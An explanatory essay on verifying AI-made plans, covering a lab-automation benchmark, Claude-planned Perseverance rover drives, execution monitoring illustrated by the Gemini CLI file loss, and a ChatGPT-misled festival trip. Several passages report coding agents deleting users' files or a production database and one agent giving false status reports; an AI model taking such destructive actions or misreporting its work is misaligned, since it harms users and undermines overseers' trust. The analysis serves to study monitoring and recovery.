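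LabCompiler next breaks the protocol into 26 standard kinds of action, such as transferring liquid or incubating a sample. It groups actions that one machine could do in a row and looks for a suitable machine among the 45 it supports. If it finds none, a person gets written instructions for the step. Code for a machine has to respect that machine's limits and pass a simulation if one is available. Eight of the machines, including the sealers and centrifuges, have no simulator, so the system checks only the command. One centrifuge, for instance, accepts speeds from 100 to 4,200 revolutions per minute.

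To test the repairs, the researchers planted one fault in each of 2,000 biology protocols. Two language models scored each repair as complete, partial or failed, and the table shows these scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Experts who rescored 30% of the answers gave similar averages. The first column shows how DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model LabCompiler runs on, scores alone.

| Planted fault | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | LabCompiler | LabCompiler with memory |
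|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or reagent | 35.0 | 61.2 | 54.0 | 63.9 |
| Contradiction between steps | 47.7 | 56.2 | 64.0 | 72.4 |
| Deleted step | 37.3 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Vague instruction | 23.7 | 25.3 | 30.6 | 35.3 |
| Average | 35.9 | 45.4 | 46.9 | 54.0 |

The "memory" is a set of notes that LabCompiler made beforehand by comparing its own repairs of 400 other faulty protocols with the correct versions. The models it was compared with had no such practice. Without the notes, LabCompiler scored about the same as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which averaged 46.8 running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

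Repeated checking helped most with faults that are visible in the text, such as two statements that contradict each other. In a separate test on 400 protocols, it raised the repair score for contradictions by 10.4 points compared with a single attempt. The score for deleted steps, which leave no text to compare, rose by only 1.7 points. With its memory, LabCompiler recognised 93.8% of the deleted steps as missing steps, but its repairs scored only 44.4. It may therefore be more useful for alerting a person to a missing step than for supplying one.

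The scoring gives no credit for asking the scientist for clarification. One example of a vague instruction replaces "500 µL of PBS", a salt solution, with "an appropriate amount of buffer". Often nobody could work out the original amount from the rest of the protocol, so the sensible response would be to ask, but a fault that remains unresolved scores zero.

The researchers also tested the systems on 259 real mistakes that experts had found in protocols by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. LabCompiler scored 55.5 with its memory and 45.8 without it, compared with 39.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone. The memory therefore helped with real mistakes as well as planted ones, although the real mistakes were of the same four kinds.

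For the step from text to machines, experts divided 100 protocols into 643 units of work and judged that machines could do 376 of them. LabCompiler assigned 74.7% of all the units correctly, and 63.3% of the machine units got code that passed the checks. The best competing results were 63.2% and 50.4%. Each protocol had almost four machine units on average, so if failures were independent, fewer than one protocol in five would have had code that passed for all its machine units. People can take over some of the failed units, but that adds to their work.

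Code that passed didn't always do what the protocol required. The two judging models gave the code an average of 53.8 out of 100 for faithfulness, with units that had no usable code scored as zero. If all the points came from passing code, that code averaged about 85.

LabCompiler and PRISM would miss different faults. Li and colleagues simulate machines separately and don't describe a model of the whole room, so their checks might not detect an arm pushing a plate into a closed lid. Repairing the text first wouldn't have prevented Flash-Lite's mistake, because the text was correct. A laboratory could repair the text, simulate the room and have a person compare the final commands with the original protocol, but neither study tested that combination. Li and colleagues didn't run any of their protocols in a laboratory, so the share of accepted workflows that would work is unknown.

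## The Perseverance drives planned by Claude

On 8 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres along the rim of Jezero Crater on Mars, and two days later it drove another 246 metres. Claude, Anthropic's language model, had planned the routes. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover for NASA, describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world (*NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026).

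A route for Perseverance is a list of waypoints, fixed positions where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Human planners usually place them no more than 100 metres apart. Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* describes how Claude did this planning. JPL's engineers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, data and knowledge from years of driving the rover. Claude examined images from a satellite orbiting Mars, joined ten-metre segments into a path, and then criticised and revised its own waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers developed for earlier Mars rovers.

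The engineers estimate that this will halve the time it takes to plan a route, but the announcements give no measurements to support the figure. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a more technical account of the rover's work, covers the dates of both drives but doesn't mention Claude. It explains how the rover drives and what has gone wrong on other routes.

### Why nobody on Earth can correct a drive

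A radio signal takes between about 4 and 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are, according to Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*. Anthropic gives the distance for these drives as 362 million kilometres. At the speed of light, the delay is

$$\frac{362 \times 10^{9}\ \text{m}}{3.00 \times 10^{8}\ \text{m/s}} \approx 1{,}207\ \text{s} \approx 20\ \text{minutes}.$$

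Suppose a picture from the rover shows its wheels starting to sink. The picture takes 20 minutes to reach Earth, and a command to stop takes another 20 to get back. The second drive averaged 98 metres per hour over two and a half hours, so the rover would cover about 65 metres in those 40 minutes even if somebody reacted at once. In practice, the team sends a plan and sees the results later.

A mistake can also be permanent, because nobody can walk over and free a stuck rover as they could a jammed plate in PRISM's laboratory. The rover Spirit got stuck in soft soil in 2009, and NASA eventually gave up trying to get it out. The team therefore has to find faults before it sends the plan, or rely on the rover to stop by itself.

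### What the digital twin tested

JPL's engineers ran Claude's commands through a digital twin of the rover before sending them. JPL reports that they verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Telemetry is the data a spacecraft sends back about itself, such as its position or the state of its motors. Anthropic describes the same step as checking the rover's projected positions and looking for hazards along the route.

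Neither announcement names the simulator. It is probably SSim, which JPL's *User Interfaces* describes as the tool for validating the rover's command sequences. SSim runs the flight software on the commands, a model of the terrain and the contents of the rover's permanent memory, much as PRISM's simulator runs the laboratory's own control program. It predicts how the rover will move, how long each command will take and which messages the software will log. Planners use the results to check for broken flight rules and forecast the resources the drive will use. SSim runs thousands of times faster than real time, so it can simulate a two-and-a-half-hour drive in less than ten seconds, and planners can test one version after another.

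The 500,000 figure measures how much of the output the engineers examined, not how many situations they tried. A single simulated drive can produce half a million values, and all of them can look normal if the terrain model omits a rock in the rover's path. The announcements don't mention how many times the simulation ran or whether it revealed any fault in Claude's commands.

A digital twin also has to match the vehicle as it ages. When JPL retested the rover's motor design for a longer life, engineers discovered that the brakes were being used much more often on Mars than their models had assumed. JPL also has a physical copy of the rover on Earth, but it couldn't drive for part of this period because engineers had taken some of its motors for those tests. Perseverance received new driving software in August 2025, with some features switched off until the team could finish testing them.

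### The sand ripples that Claude hadn't seen

Anthropic describes one correction to Claude's plan. After images from the rover's own cameras gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had. Anthropic calls the changes minor and notes that Claude hadn't seen these images. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* explains that the drivers also set the start of the second route themselves, using pictures of the ground ahead. JPL's announcement that the AI created a route "without the input of human route planners" therefore doesn't describe the whole plan that went to Mars.

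JPL also states that the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which human planners combine images from space with images from the rover. JPL may have meant only the satellite images and slope data, which it later lists as Claude's material. In any case, the drivers who approved the route had seen images from the rover that Claude hadn't.

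The review was probably useful because they had extra information. A second copy of Claude with the same satellite images might have criticised the route at length without noticing how far the ripples reached.

A simulator can have the same gap. If engineers build the terrain model only from satellite images, it will also lack any ripples too faint to see in those images. The plan can then pass the test because both lack the same fact, as with the 30-day wait in the apartment sale. The announcements don't specify whether the terrain model for these drives included the rover's own pictures.

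Terrain data for the Moon falls further short of what simulators need. *RSIM Lunar Surface Simulator* (Allan, 2025) describes software for VIPER, a NASA rover designed to look for ice near the Moon's south pole. The simulation needs terrain data at least 20 times finer than the best available, so the software adds synthetic detail. Synthetic rocks can be used to test whether a rover copes with rocks in general, but not whether a real rock blocks a particular route.

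Better pictures also don't always show how much grip the wheels will have. In autumn 2024, Perseverance began climbing Summerland Trail, a slope of 15–20°, on a route planned by people. The team expected an easy drive because the slope was moderate and the ground looked like ground that two rovers had already crossed. Neither the pictures nor the planners' experience revealed that it was much looser, and many drives stopped early because the wheels were slipping. The rover reached the top only after the planners moved the route towards some exposed rocks and had it drive across the slope and backwards.

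### The rover's own obstacle avoidance

Perseverance can steer around obstacles by itself, so Claude didn't have to find every rock. Its navigation system, AutoNav, takes pictures as the rover drives, builds a 3D map and chooses a course between waypoints, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the paths the rover considered from moment to moment on 10 December.

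AutoNav and the waypoints make up for each other's limits. AutoNav detects fine detail but scans only about 15 metres ahead, according to Mars Daily, so it could follow a clear path into a dead end. The waypoints come from images that cover the whole route in less detail. They only have to be placed so that a safe path exists from each one to the next.

The rover also has "keep-in zones", areas that AutoNav must stay inside when it picks a path. They limit how far the rover can stray if a waypoint is hard to reach.

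By December 2025, Perseverance had covered about three quarters of its distance in the mode that lets AutoNav steer around obstacles. For most of the rest, it simply followed the path from Earth. Maimone and colleagues also report that the rover measured its real movement with its cameras on more than 99% of its driving. This makes it possible to calculate slip, the share of the intended movement that doesn't happen. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, define it as

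$$S = \frac{\lVert p_{\text{wheels}} - p_{\text{cameras}} \rVert}{d_{\text{wheels}}},$$

where the two $p$'s are the positions estimated from the wheels and from the cameras, and $d_{\text{wheels}}$ is the distance that the wheels have rolled. If the wheels roll ten metres in a straight line and the rover advances six, the slip is 40%. The rover stops when the slip exceeds a limit, which is a form of execution monitoring.

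The trouble is that this measurement comes only once the wheels are in the sand. AutoNav judges the ground ahead mainly by its shape, and smooth sand can have a perfectly safe shape. Chiu and colleagues therefore trained a model on 45 kilometres of Perseverance's drives to predict slip from pictures. For each patch of ground, it estimates a middle value $q_{50}$, a low value $q_{10}$ and a high value $q_{90}$, and assigns the cost

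$$\max(q_{90} - q_{10},\ q_{50}).$$

Suppose the model predicts 10% slip, with a plausible range of 5% to 60%. The penalty is then 55%, so the planner avoids the patch because the prediction is uncertain. This caution makes sense, since the rover has seldom slipped badly and the drives contain few examples of the ground that matters most. The researchers have connected the model to AutoNav on a test rover on Earth.

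Limits that are too cautious also cause problems. AutoNav originally rejected slopes steeper than 16°, a figure based on tests of a Curiosity-type rover in pure sand dunes. For two months in 2024, it couldn't drive at all because the ground was too steep or too rocky for its settings. Some of the rejections were probably false alarms, on slopes that would have been safe. The team later raised the slope limit, relying partly on Monte Carlo studies, which repeat a simulation many times with random variations.

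### Running one plan many times

A single simulated run shows one way a plan could turn out. On real ground, the wheels may slip a little more or a camera may misjudge a distance, so a plan that works in one run may fail in the next. Planning researchers call predicting a plan's course *projection*, and they can repeat it with different random outcomes.

Drew McDermott, who organised the first planning competition, and Michael Beetz developed this idea for robots in the 1990s. Their software predicted several possible runs of a robot's plan, looked for failures in them and revised the plan to prevent those failures. Beetz later used sampled predictions to plan the errands of a robot courier in an office. A few runs are enough to find common faults, but finding rare ones takes many more.

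*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) applies repeated simulation to a rover modelled on VIPER. The rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites, survey at least 190 metres of ground and reach an exit point. Each drilling takes 5.5 hours, which leaves about 7.5 hours for driving. The rover's speed varies with the direction of the sun, which can dazzle the cameras, and with random delays.

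A planning program chooses the route, rather than a language model. The software can then simulate the route any number of times with randomly drawn speeds, and report how often the rover finishes everything on time and how long the slowest runs take. The average time alone doesn't show how often the rover would be late, because a route that averages seven hours could be late in one run in 50 or one in five.

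However, only the speed varies randomly between runs. The map stays the same, so a crater missing from it is missing from every run. Scientists also get explanations of the results from a language model, and 9.1% of its answers didn't match the planner's output. A scientist who asks about a route's risk would benefit from checking the numbers too.

Steinmetz and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, test action policies instead of fixed plans. A policy is a rule or trained program that chooses an action in any given state, as AutoNav does when it picks a path. Their method searches for difficult states using random walks biased towards those where the policy performs badly. A failure counts as a bug only if a better policy would have succeeded from the same state. For example, if a rover starts in sand so deep that no command could free it, its failure to escape isn't a bug.

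This kind of search finds weaknesses sooner than random runs do. But it picks hard cases on purpose, so its failure rate is a poor estimate of how often the policy will fail in use.

### How much a clean record proves

If random runs of a plan produce no failures at all, simple arithmetic gives a limit on the failure rate. Suppose that each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

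$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation is poor for only a few runs, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
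|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The rule applies to any kind of repeated test. Nothing in JPL's or Anthropic's accounts suggests that the engineers used it for these drives.

Repeated tests can easily fail to be independent. A simulator with no random element gives the same result every time it runs the same plan, so 300 runs provide no more evidence than one.

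The simulated conditions also have to match the real ones. Suppose a simulator contains no loose sand, but one in 20 real routes crosses some, and the rover gets stuck on half of those. About 2.5% of real drives would then fail because of sand, and neither 300 nor 30,000 successful simulated runs would reveal it.

By December 2025, the camera measurements of movement that Perseverance uses to track its position had succeeded 99.83% of the time. But 34 failures, 42% of the mission's total, occurred on a single 75-metre stretch of almost featureless ground, where the software found nothing in the pictures to track. Tests on ordinary ground would have predicted the average success rate accurately but greatly underestimated the failures on that stretch.

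### What two successful drives can show

The drives show that the process can work. Claude wrote commands that the flight software accepted, JPL's engineers found them good enough to send after some changes, and the rover safely reached the end of both routes.

The two drives provide almost no evidence of how often such a plan would fail. Even if they count as independent tests, two successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. They also took place two days apart in the same region, so they tested few of the conditions Perseverance meets. Nobody thinks the true rate is near 78%, but that confidence comes from the simulation, the drivers' review and long experience with AutoNav.

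The results also don't show how good Claude's part of the plan was. If Claude had placed two waypoints with a boulder between them, AutoNav would probably have steered the rover around it and the drive would still have succeeded. The drivers' changes at the sand ripples may have prevented a failure, or the original route may have been fine. Finding out would have required driving the uncorrected route, which would have been an unreasonable risk.

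There is also no comparison with human planners. Perseverance had already driven 411.7 metres in one day in June 2025, so the December drives were not unusually long for it, and two successes would have been unsurprising whoever chose the waypoints.

JPL could learn more about the quality of Claude's plans without risking the rover. Engineers could have Claude and human planners draw routes over the same ground from the same images, then ask rover drivers to review the routes without knowing who drew which. The number and seriousness of the drivers' corrections would measure quality more directly than the outcome of a drive does.

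Old drives would be useful too, because the rover recorded where its wheels slipped. Summerland Trail would be a hard test, since experienced planners misjudged it. The engineers would have to make sure that Claude's training data didn't include accounts of the climb.

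## The Gemini CLI file loss and the monitoring of plans during execution

Perseverance stops by itself when its wheels slip too much, but a coding agent on a personal computer often has no such limit. In July 2025, Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, apparently failed to create a folder, carried on as if it existed, and lost the files it was supposed to move there.

The files belonged to Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware. According to Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025), Gupta isn't a developer and was comparing Claude Code with Gemini CLI, which ran on the now superseded Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lost code was only an experiment.

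### The commands

Gupta asked the agent to rename its working folder and move the files in it to "anuraag_xyz project". WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) describes what followed. A discussion of Gupta's own account on the programmers' forum Hacker News, copied on frontpage, gives further details.

1. Gemini found that it couldn't rename the folder it was in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
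2. It used the command `mkdir` ("make directory") to create `..\anuraag_xyz project`. The two dots stand for the folder one level up, in this case Gupta's desktop.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where the asterisk stands for every file.
4. Some subfolders were still in the old place, so it moved them separately.
5. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked Gemini to undo the changes. Gemini searched for the files without success. Its working folder was now empty.

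Gemini detected the problem in step 1 and worked around it, but treated step 2 as successful. Its later explanation, that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", was a guess based on the conversation record.

### How a move can destroy a file

On Windows, `move` also renames files. Ribbit App Development's *Move to a Different Directory* explains that if the target is an existing folder, the file goes into it under its own name. If nothing exists at the target path, the file takes the target's name instead. Suppose that `mkdir` has failed and an agent moves two files, one at a time:

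```
move notes.txt "..\anuraag_xyz project"
move app.py "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

The first command moves `notes.txt` to the desktop and renames it "anuraag_xyz project". The second can then replace that file with `app.py`. If the agent moved 50 files this way, only the last would remain.

This is Gupta's explanation, which WinBuzzer repeats. So does the incident record, AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* (2025). But Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge of how the Windows CLI tool actually works" and had analysed the incident with the help of AI. Several details don't fit:

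- Gemini moved the files with a single command. According to Ribbit App Development, moving several files to a missing folder with an asterisk causes an error. A commenter on Hacker News quotes the message as "Cannot move multiple files to a single file".
- Windows normally asks before it overwrites a file. Microsoft documents an exception for commands in a batch script, a file of stored commands. Gemini CLI may have run its commands that way, but nobody has shown that it did.
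- One file should have been left on the desktop. A commenter who went through the output found no such file.

In PowerShell, a newer command program for Windows, if the target folder is missing, the first file instead takes the folder's name and the command then reports an error, according to Microsoft's *Move-Item*. The incident record describes Gupta's log as a PowerShell conversation, but according to a guide on Zenn, Gemini CLI uses the older Command Prompt by default. Based on their documentation, neither program would overwrite a whole folder of files with one `move *`.

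Commenters on frontpage suggested other causes. One thought that a restriction might have blocked `mkdir`, because the desktop lay outside the folder in which Gemini CLI was supposed to work. Another suspected that the agent's own software had deleted the files because their destination was off limits. A third thought that Gemini had created the folder but then searched for it in the wrong place, though this wouldn't explain why Gupta couldn't find it.

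Google did not respond to Mashable before publication. The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) mentions urgent patches. But this AI-generated summary combines the file loss with a separate flaw that let data leak unnoticed, so it isn't evidence that Google fixed the cause of Gupta's loss. After a Google coding tool deleted another developer's data later that year, a spokesperson said the company was investigating, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

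### What the rest of the plan needs

A robot at the Stanford Research Institute faced the same kind of problem half a century earlier. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes how it pushed boxes from room to room. One program, STRIPS, wrote the plans, and another, PLANEX, supervised their execution. At every step, PLANEX had to determine whether the plan had worked so far, which part still had to run, and whether that part could run in the current state.

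The last question covers more than the next action. To answer it, start from the goal and work backwards. Let $K(i)$ be the facts that must hold just before step $i$ for the rest of the plan to succeed. If the plan has $n$ steps, $K(n+1)$ is the goal. For every earlier point,

$$K(i) = \text{pre}(a_i) \cup \big(K(i+1) \setminus \text{add}(a_i)\big), \quad\text{provided that}\quad \text{del}(a_i) \cap K(i+1) = \varnothing.$$

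Here $\text{pre}(a_i)$ contains the preconditions of step $i$, $\text{add}(a_i)$ the facts it makes true and $\text{del}(a_i)$ the facts it makes false. $K(i)$ consists of the preconditions of step $i$, plus whatever the later steps and the goal require that step $i$ doesn't make true. If step $i$ makes any fact in $K(i+1)$ false, the rest of the plan can't succeed from any state.

In a two-file version of Gupta's request, "old" is the original folder and "new" is the one that Gemini tried to create.

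| Step | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Create new | Agent may write to the desktop; name is unused | New exists | Name is unused |
| 2. Move `notes.txt` | New exists; `notes.txt` is in old | `notes.txt` is in new | `notes.txt` is in old |
| 3. Move `app.py` | New exists; `app.py` is in old | `app.py` is in new | `app.py` is in old |

The goal is to have both files in new. Working backwards gives:

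- $K(4)$: `notes.txt` is in new, and `app.py` is in new.
- $K(3)$: new exists, `app.py` is in old, and `notes.txt` is in new.
- $K(2)$: new exists, `notes.txt` is in old, and `app.py` is in old.
- $K(1)$: the agent may write to the desktop, the name is unused, `notes.txt` is in old, and `app.py` is in old.

For example, $K(3)$ is $K(4)$ without "`app.py` is in new", which step 3 supplies, plus the two preconditions of step 3. No step makes false a fact that the rest of the plan needs.

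If `mkdir` fails, both files are still in old, but new doesn't exist. $K(2)is false, so a monitor that checks it will stop the agent before any file is moved. Gemini's `move *` combined steps 2 and 3, but it depends on the same three facts, so the monitor would stop the agent there too.

This assumes that `mkdir` failed. If the folder existed and the files disappeared for another reason, $K(2)$ would have been true, and the next check would have come only after `move *` had run on every file. Moving one file first and looking for it in the new folder would have put only that file at risk.

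### Triangle tables

Fikes and colleagues stored these facts in a *triangle table*. Each row lists what a step needs, and each column shows where those facts come from. For the two files, a table containing only the facts the plan uses looks like this:

| Needed for | True from the start | Supplied by step 1 | Supplied by step 2 | Supplied by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Agent may write to the desktop; name is unused | | | |
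| Step 2 | `notes.txt` is in old | New exists | | |
| Step 3 | `app.py` is in old | New exists | | |
| Goal | | | `notes.txt` is in new | `app.py` is in new |

$K(2)$ consists of the facts in the row for step 2 and all rows below it, within the columns to the left of "Supplied by step 2". Fikes and colleagues call this rectangle a *kernel*. It contains the same three facts as the calculation above.

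The table also shows which surprises don't matter. In an imagined example from the paper, the robot has to push a box to a window, climb onto the box and close the window. When the robot gets there, it finds another box already under the window. The stored plan refers to any suitable box, so PLANEX can use this one and carry on. A monitor that compared the room with the exact state expected would raise a false alarm.

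PLANEX could also skip steps or repeat them. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes how the first version ran only the part of a plan that the task still required. In the file example, a monitor could test $K(4)$, $K(3)$, $K(2)$ and $K(1)$ in that order and resume from the first that holds:

- If both files are already in new, $K(4)$ holds and there is nothing left to do.
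- If somebody has already created the folder, $K(2)$ holds and the agent can skip `mkdir`.
- If `mkdir` failed because of a passing fault, $K(1)$ still holds and the agent can try again.
- If the agent may not write to the desktop, none of them holds. It needs a new plan, such as creating the folder inside the one it is working in.

Planning researchers call this backward calculation *regression*. A recent blog post with the same title as the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, reports that regression still helps programs learn to plan better than current state-of-the-art methods.

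The $K$ sets can be used to check only whether the plan still works. If a quicker way to reach the goal appears during the run, the facts in $K(i)$ still hold, so the monitor does not signal a change. Checking whether the plan is still the best one would require further conditions on plan cost.

### Responding to a failed check

*Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs* (De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski, 1998) describes a robot that builds a tower of lettered blocks spelling "Rome" or "Paris" while somebody else may move the blocks. After each action, the monitor checks whether anything has changed and whether the change could affect the outcome. If not, the robot continues. Otherwise, a simple planner works out how to restore the earlier situation, and the robot resumes its program.

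De Giacomo and colleagues expected that it would be difficult for the robot's programmer to anticipate every problem, so they preferred to let inexperienced people write simple programs and have an expert write the monitor. The same division makes sense for coding agents, because somebody like Gupta shouldn't have to explain what to do if a folder is missing.

They also distinguish two ways of running a program. A *brave* controller commits to any action that is possible now, and so may reach a dead end. A *cautious* one first works through the rest of the program and commits only if it can finish, but it can't look ahead when later choices depend on what the robot's sensors will detect.

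Checking the plan before step 1 would not have protected Gupta's files. In the domain model, `mkdir` always creates the folder, so the whole plan would have passed. Only a check of the real disk after step 1 could have shown that the folder wasn't there.

De Giacomo and colleagues assume that outside events cause every difference between the expected state and the real one, and that the robot observes all such events. In the Gemini case, probably nobody interfered. Their method can still cover it by inferring a fictitious event from the facts the robot observes, a technique they propose for another purpose. The monitor would treat the missing folder as if somebody had deleted it immediately after `mkdir`.

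### Three kinds of check

A monitor can test only the preconditions of the next action, or everything in $K(i)$. It can also read back each change, that is, look at the disk after every command to see whether the intended result is there. WinBuzzer, following Gupta's analysis, identifies the lack of such a check as the main technical failure. The three methods find different faults:

| What goes wrong | Next action only | All of $K(i)$ | Reading back |
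|---|---|---|---|
| `mkdir` fails | Found before any move | Found before any move | Found before any move |
| Another program deletes `app.py` after step 1 | Found after `notes.txt` has moved | Found before any move | Found after the attempt to move `app.py` |
| `notes.txt` vanishes while being moved | Missed | Found before `app.py` moves | Found before `app.py` moves |
| New already contains a different `notes.txt`, which the move replaces | Missed | Missed | Missed |

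All three methods miss the last fault because the goal doesn't require the other `notes.txt` to be kept. To catch it, somebody would have to think of adding a condition such as "no file in new has the same name as a file in old". Reading back wouldn't catch it even if it compared the contents, since the new file would be exactly as intended.

Testing all of $K(i)$ takes the most work. With 100 files, the set contains 101 facts before every move, namely that the folder exists and that each file is in the right place, so the whole run needs 10,100 tests. Testing only the next action takes 200 tests, and reading back takes 101, including one for the folder. The difference hardly matters here, because all 101 facts can be checked at once by listing the contents of both folders. It would matter if checking each fact required a slow request to another company's database.

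Reading back must also include checking the disk, because a command's report can be misleading. One commenter on frontpage moved a single file to a missing folder on Linux, where the equivalent command renames files in the same way. The command returned a status of 0, which usually means success. It had worked as specified, but someone who expected a folder would have wanted an error.

Some commands can test the precondition themselves. According to Ribbit App Development, adding a backslash to the end of the target path makes `move` fail if the folder doesn't exist. The agent then can't rename the file by accident, and no other program can delete the folder between the check and the move. But somebody has to make sure the language model always includes the backslash.

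### Why agents are harder to monitor than robots

STRIPS had a written list of preconditions and effects for every action, so calculating $K(i)$ required no extra knowledge. Coding agents usually issue commands without such a list. People could write rules for the most common commands, such as those that create, move and delete files, much as Soteria's monitor uses a contract for each tool. But coding agents can also run programs they have just written, for which no rules exist.

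The agent could instead state the expected effect before each command. This would be enough for reading back the result, because the effect of `mkdir` is that the folder exists. It works less well for preconditions, because a model that doesn't know that `move` renames files when the destination folder is missing probably won't list that folder as a precondition.

Observing the state is a second difficulty. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes a monitor that receives new information as logical facts. An agent has to extract the facts from text on a screen, and it may misread the text or receive only part of it. One commenter on Hacker News reported coding tools that cut off a command's output or didn't detect that the command had failed. Another described Claude Sonnet repeatedly rewriting tests that had already passed because it couldn't read the result.

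Agents also have to check, which those tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues seldom did. Gemini may not have been able to. The new folder was supposed to be on the desktop, outside Gemini's working folder, and Gemini told Gupta that security restrictions prevented it from searching there. A monitor with the same restrictions couldn't have confirmed that the new folder existed. In that case, the monitor should treat the folder's existence as unknown, and the agent shouldn't take any step that could destroy files until somebody has found out whether the folder exists.

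Checks take time too, but a rough calculation shows when they are worth it. Suppose that a check takes two seconds, that creating a folder fails once in 1,000 times, and that replacing the lost files would take ten hours. The expected loss without the check is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 36{,}000\ \text{s} = 36\ \text{s},$$

which is 18 times the cost of checking. If the agent were only reading a file, a failure would cost a few seconds and the check wouldn't be worthwhile. It therefore makes sense to concentrate checks before actions that nobody can undo, such as permanent deletions, payments and sent messages.

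### Dry runs, snapshots and sandboxes

A *dry run* lists what a command would do without doing it. If the list showed `notes.txt` and `app.py` ending up at the same path, a person or program could spot the collision. But a dry run of several commands has to track their effects. A dry run of `mkdir` doesn't create the folder, so a separate dry run of `move` would report a problem even in a good plan. A program that records the folder as created is acting as a simulator, and would again assume that `mkdir` succeeds.

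A *snapshot* is a saved copy of the state that the user can return to. Programmers often make one with Git, a program that records versions of files. According to Mashable, Gupta now advises people to save their code to GitHub, an online service, at each milestone. The copy should be somewhere the agent can't reach, because an agent that can delete a project can usually delete the local Git record too. Restoring a snapshot doesn't reverse effects outside the saved files. If an agent opens a security hole and somebody copies private data through it, restoring the old files won't make the data private again.

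A *sandbox* limits which files and programs the agent can reach. The files Gupta lost were in the folder the agent was supposed to work on, so a sandbox would have helped him only if it had contained a copy of them. If the commenter's suspicion about `mkdir` is right, a restriction of this kind started the problem by stopping the agent from creating the new folder.

Sandboxes matter more when a command reaches further than intended. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* recounts a case from October 2025 in which Claude Code ran a deletion command from the top of a developer's file system. The system refused thousands of the deletions because the agent didn't have permission to change those files. Ordinary permissions protect the operating system, but an agent running under the user's account can normally delete the user's documents. In another case a few weeks later, a developer lost files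 on a Mac and couldn't recover them because the computer had already wiped the freed space. Docker has an interest in telling such stories because it sells software for isolating programs. The stories also don't show how common these accidents are.

### Recovery from failed steps

Agents can often recover from a visible failure. The GPT-5.4 agent tested by Rezaeian and colleagues usually did so after a rejected request, and Gemini found another approach after its first obstacle, which was also visible. The missing folder was harder to recover from because Gemini didn't detect the problem until the files were gone.

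Two 2025 accounts from the frontpage thread show how much recovering a file depends on what earlier text the agent can still access. In the first, Claude was supposed to remove an unused function but deleted the whole file. It noticed the mistake and ran an undo command. The user thought this was the wrong command, but it worked because the agent had instructions to save a version after every command. In the second, GitHub Copilot damaged a file while editing it, deleted it and tried to rewrite it from memory, but failed because the model no longer had enough of the original text in its working context. The user could still restore the file with the editor's undo function.

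An agent's report on its recovery also needs checking. it-daily's *Gemini Deletes 30,000 Lines of Production Code in Autonomous AI Incident* relays a user's claim that Gemini 3.5 removed much of a working application's code and then produced false status reports. A compromised software package had reportedly influenced the agent. The story rests on a single Reddit post, but if it is accurate, a monitor could have detected the loss by counting the files but not by relying on the agent's reports.

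A system's reports can also overstate the damage. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a technology investor. According to the AI Incident Database report, Replit's platform indicated that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it by rolling the database back to an earlier version.

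## Travel plans and other instructions that people approve or follow

On the first weekend of September 2026, more than ten coaches of tourists arrived in Jurilovca, a village in Romania, for a fish soup festival that wasn't taking place. According to Europa FM's *Tulcea* (2026), the local authorities had announced that there would be no festival that year, and the town hall had used the money for other things. Residents and tourists said the false information came from social media and ChatGPT.

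The trip's only false precondition was that the festival would be on that weekend. The coaches, roads and village were all as expected, so nothing went wrong until the visitors arrived.

Antena 3 CNN's *Sute de turiști s-au dus în weekend la un festival* (2026) describes a false social media report about a festival, which ChatGPT later confirmed. Some tourists may have checked the post by asking ChatGPT, but both sources may have drawn on the same pages about earlier festivals. Two plan validators that use the same domain model have the same weakness, since an error in the model can affect both.

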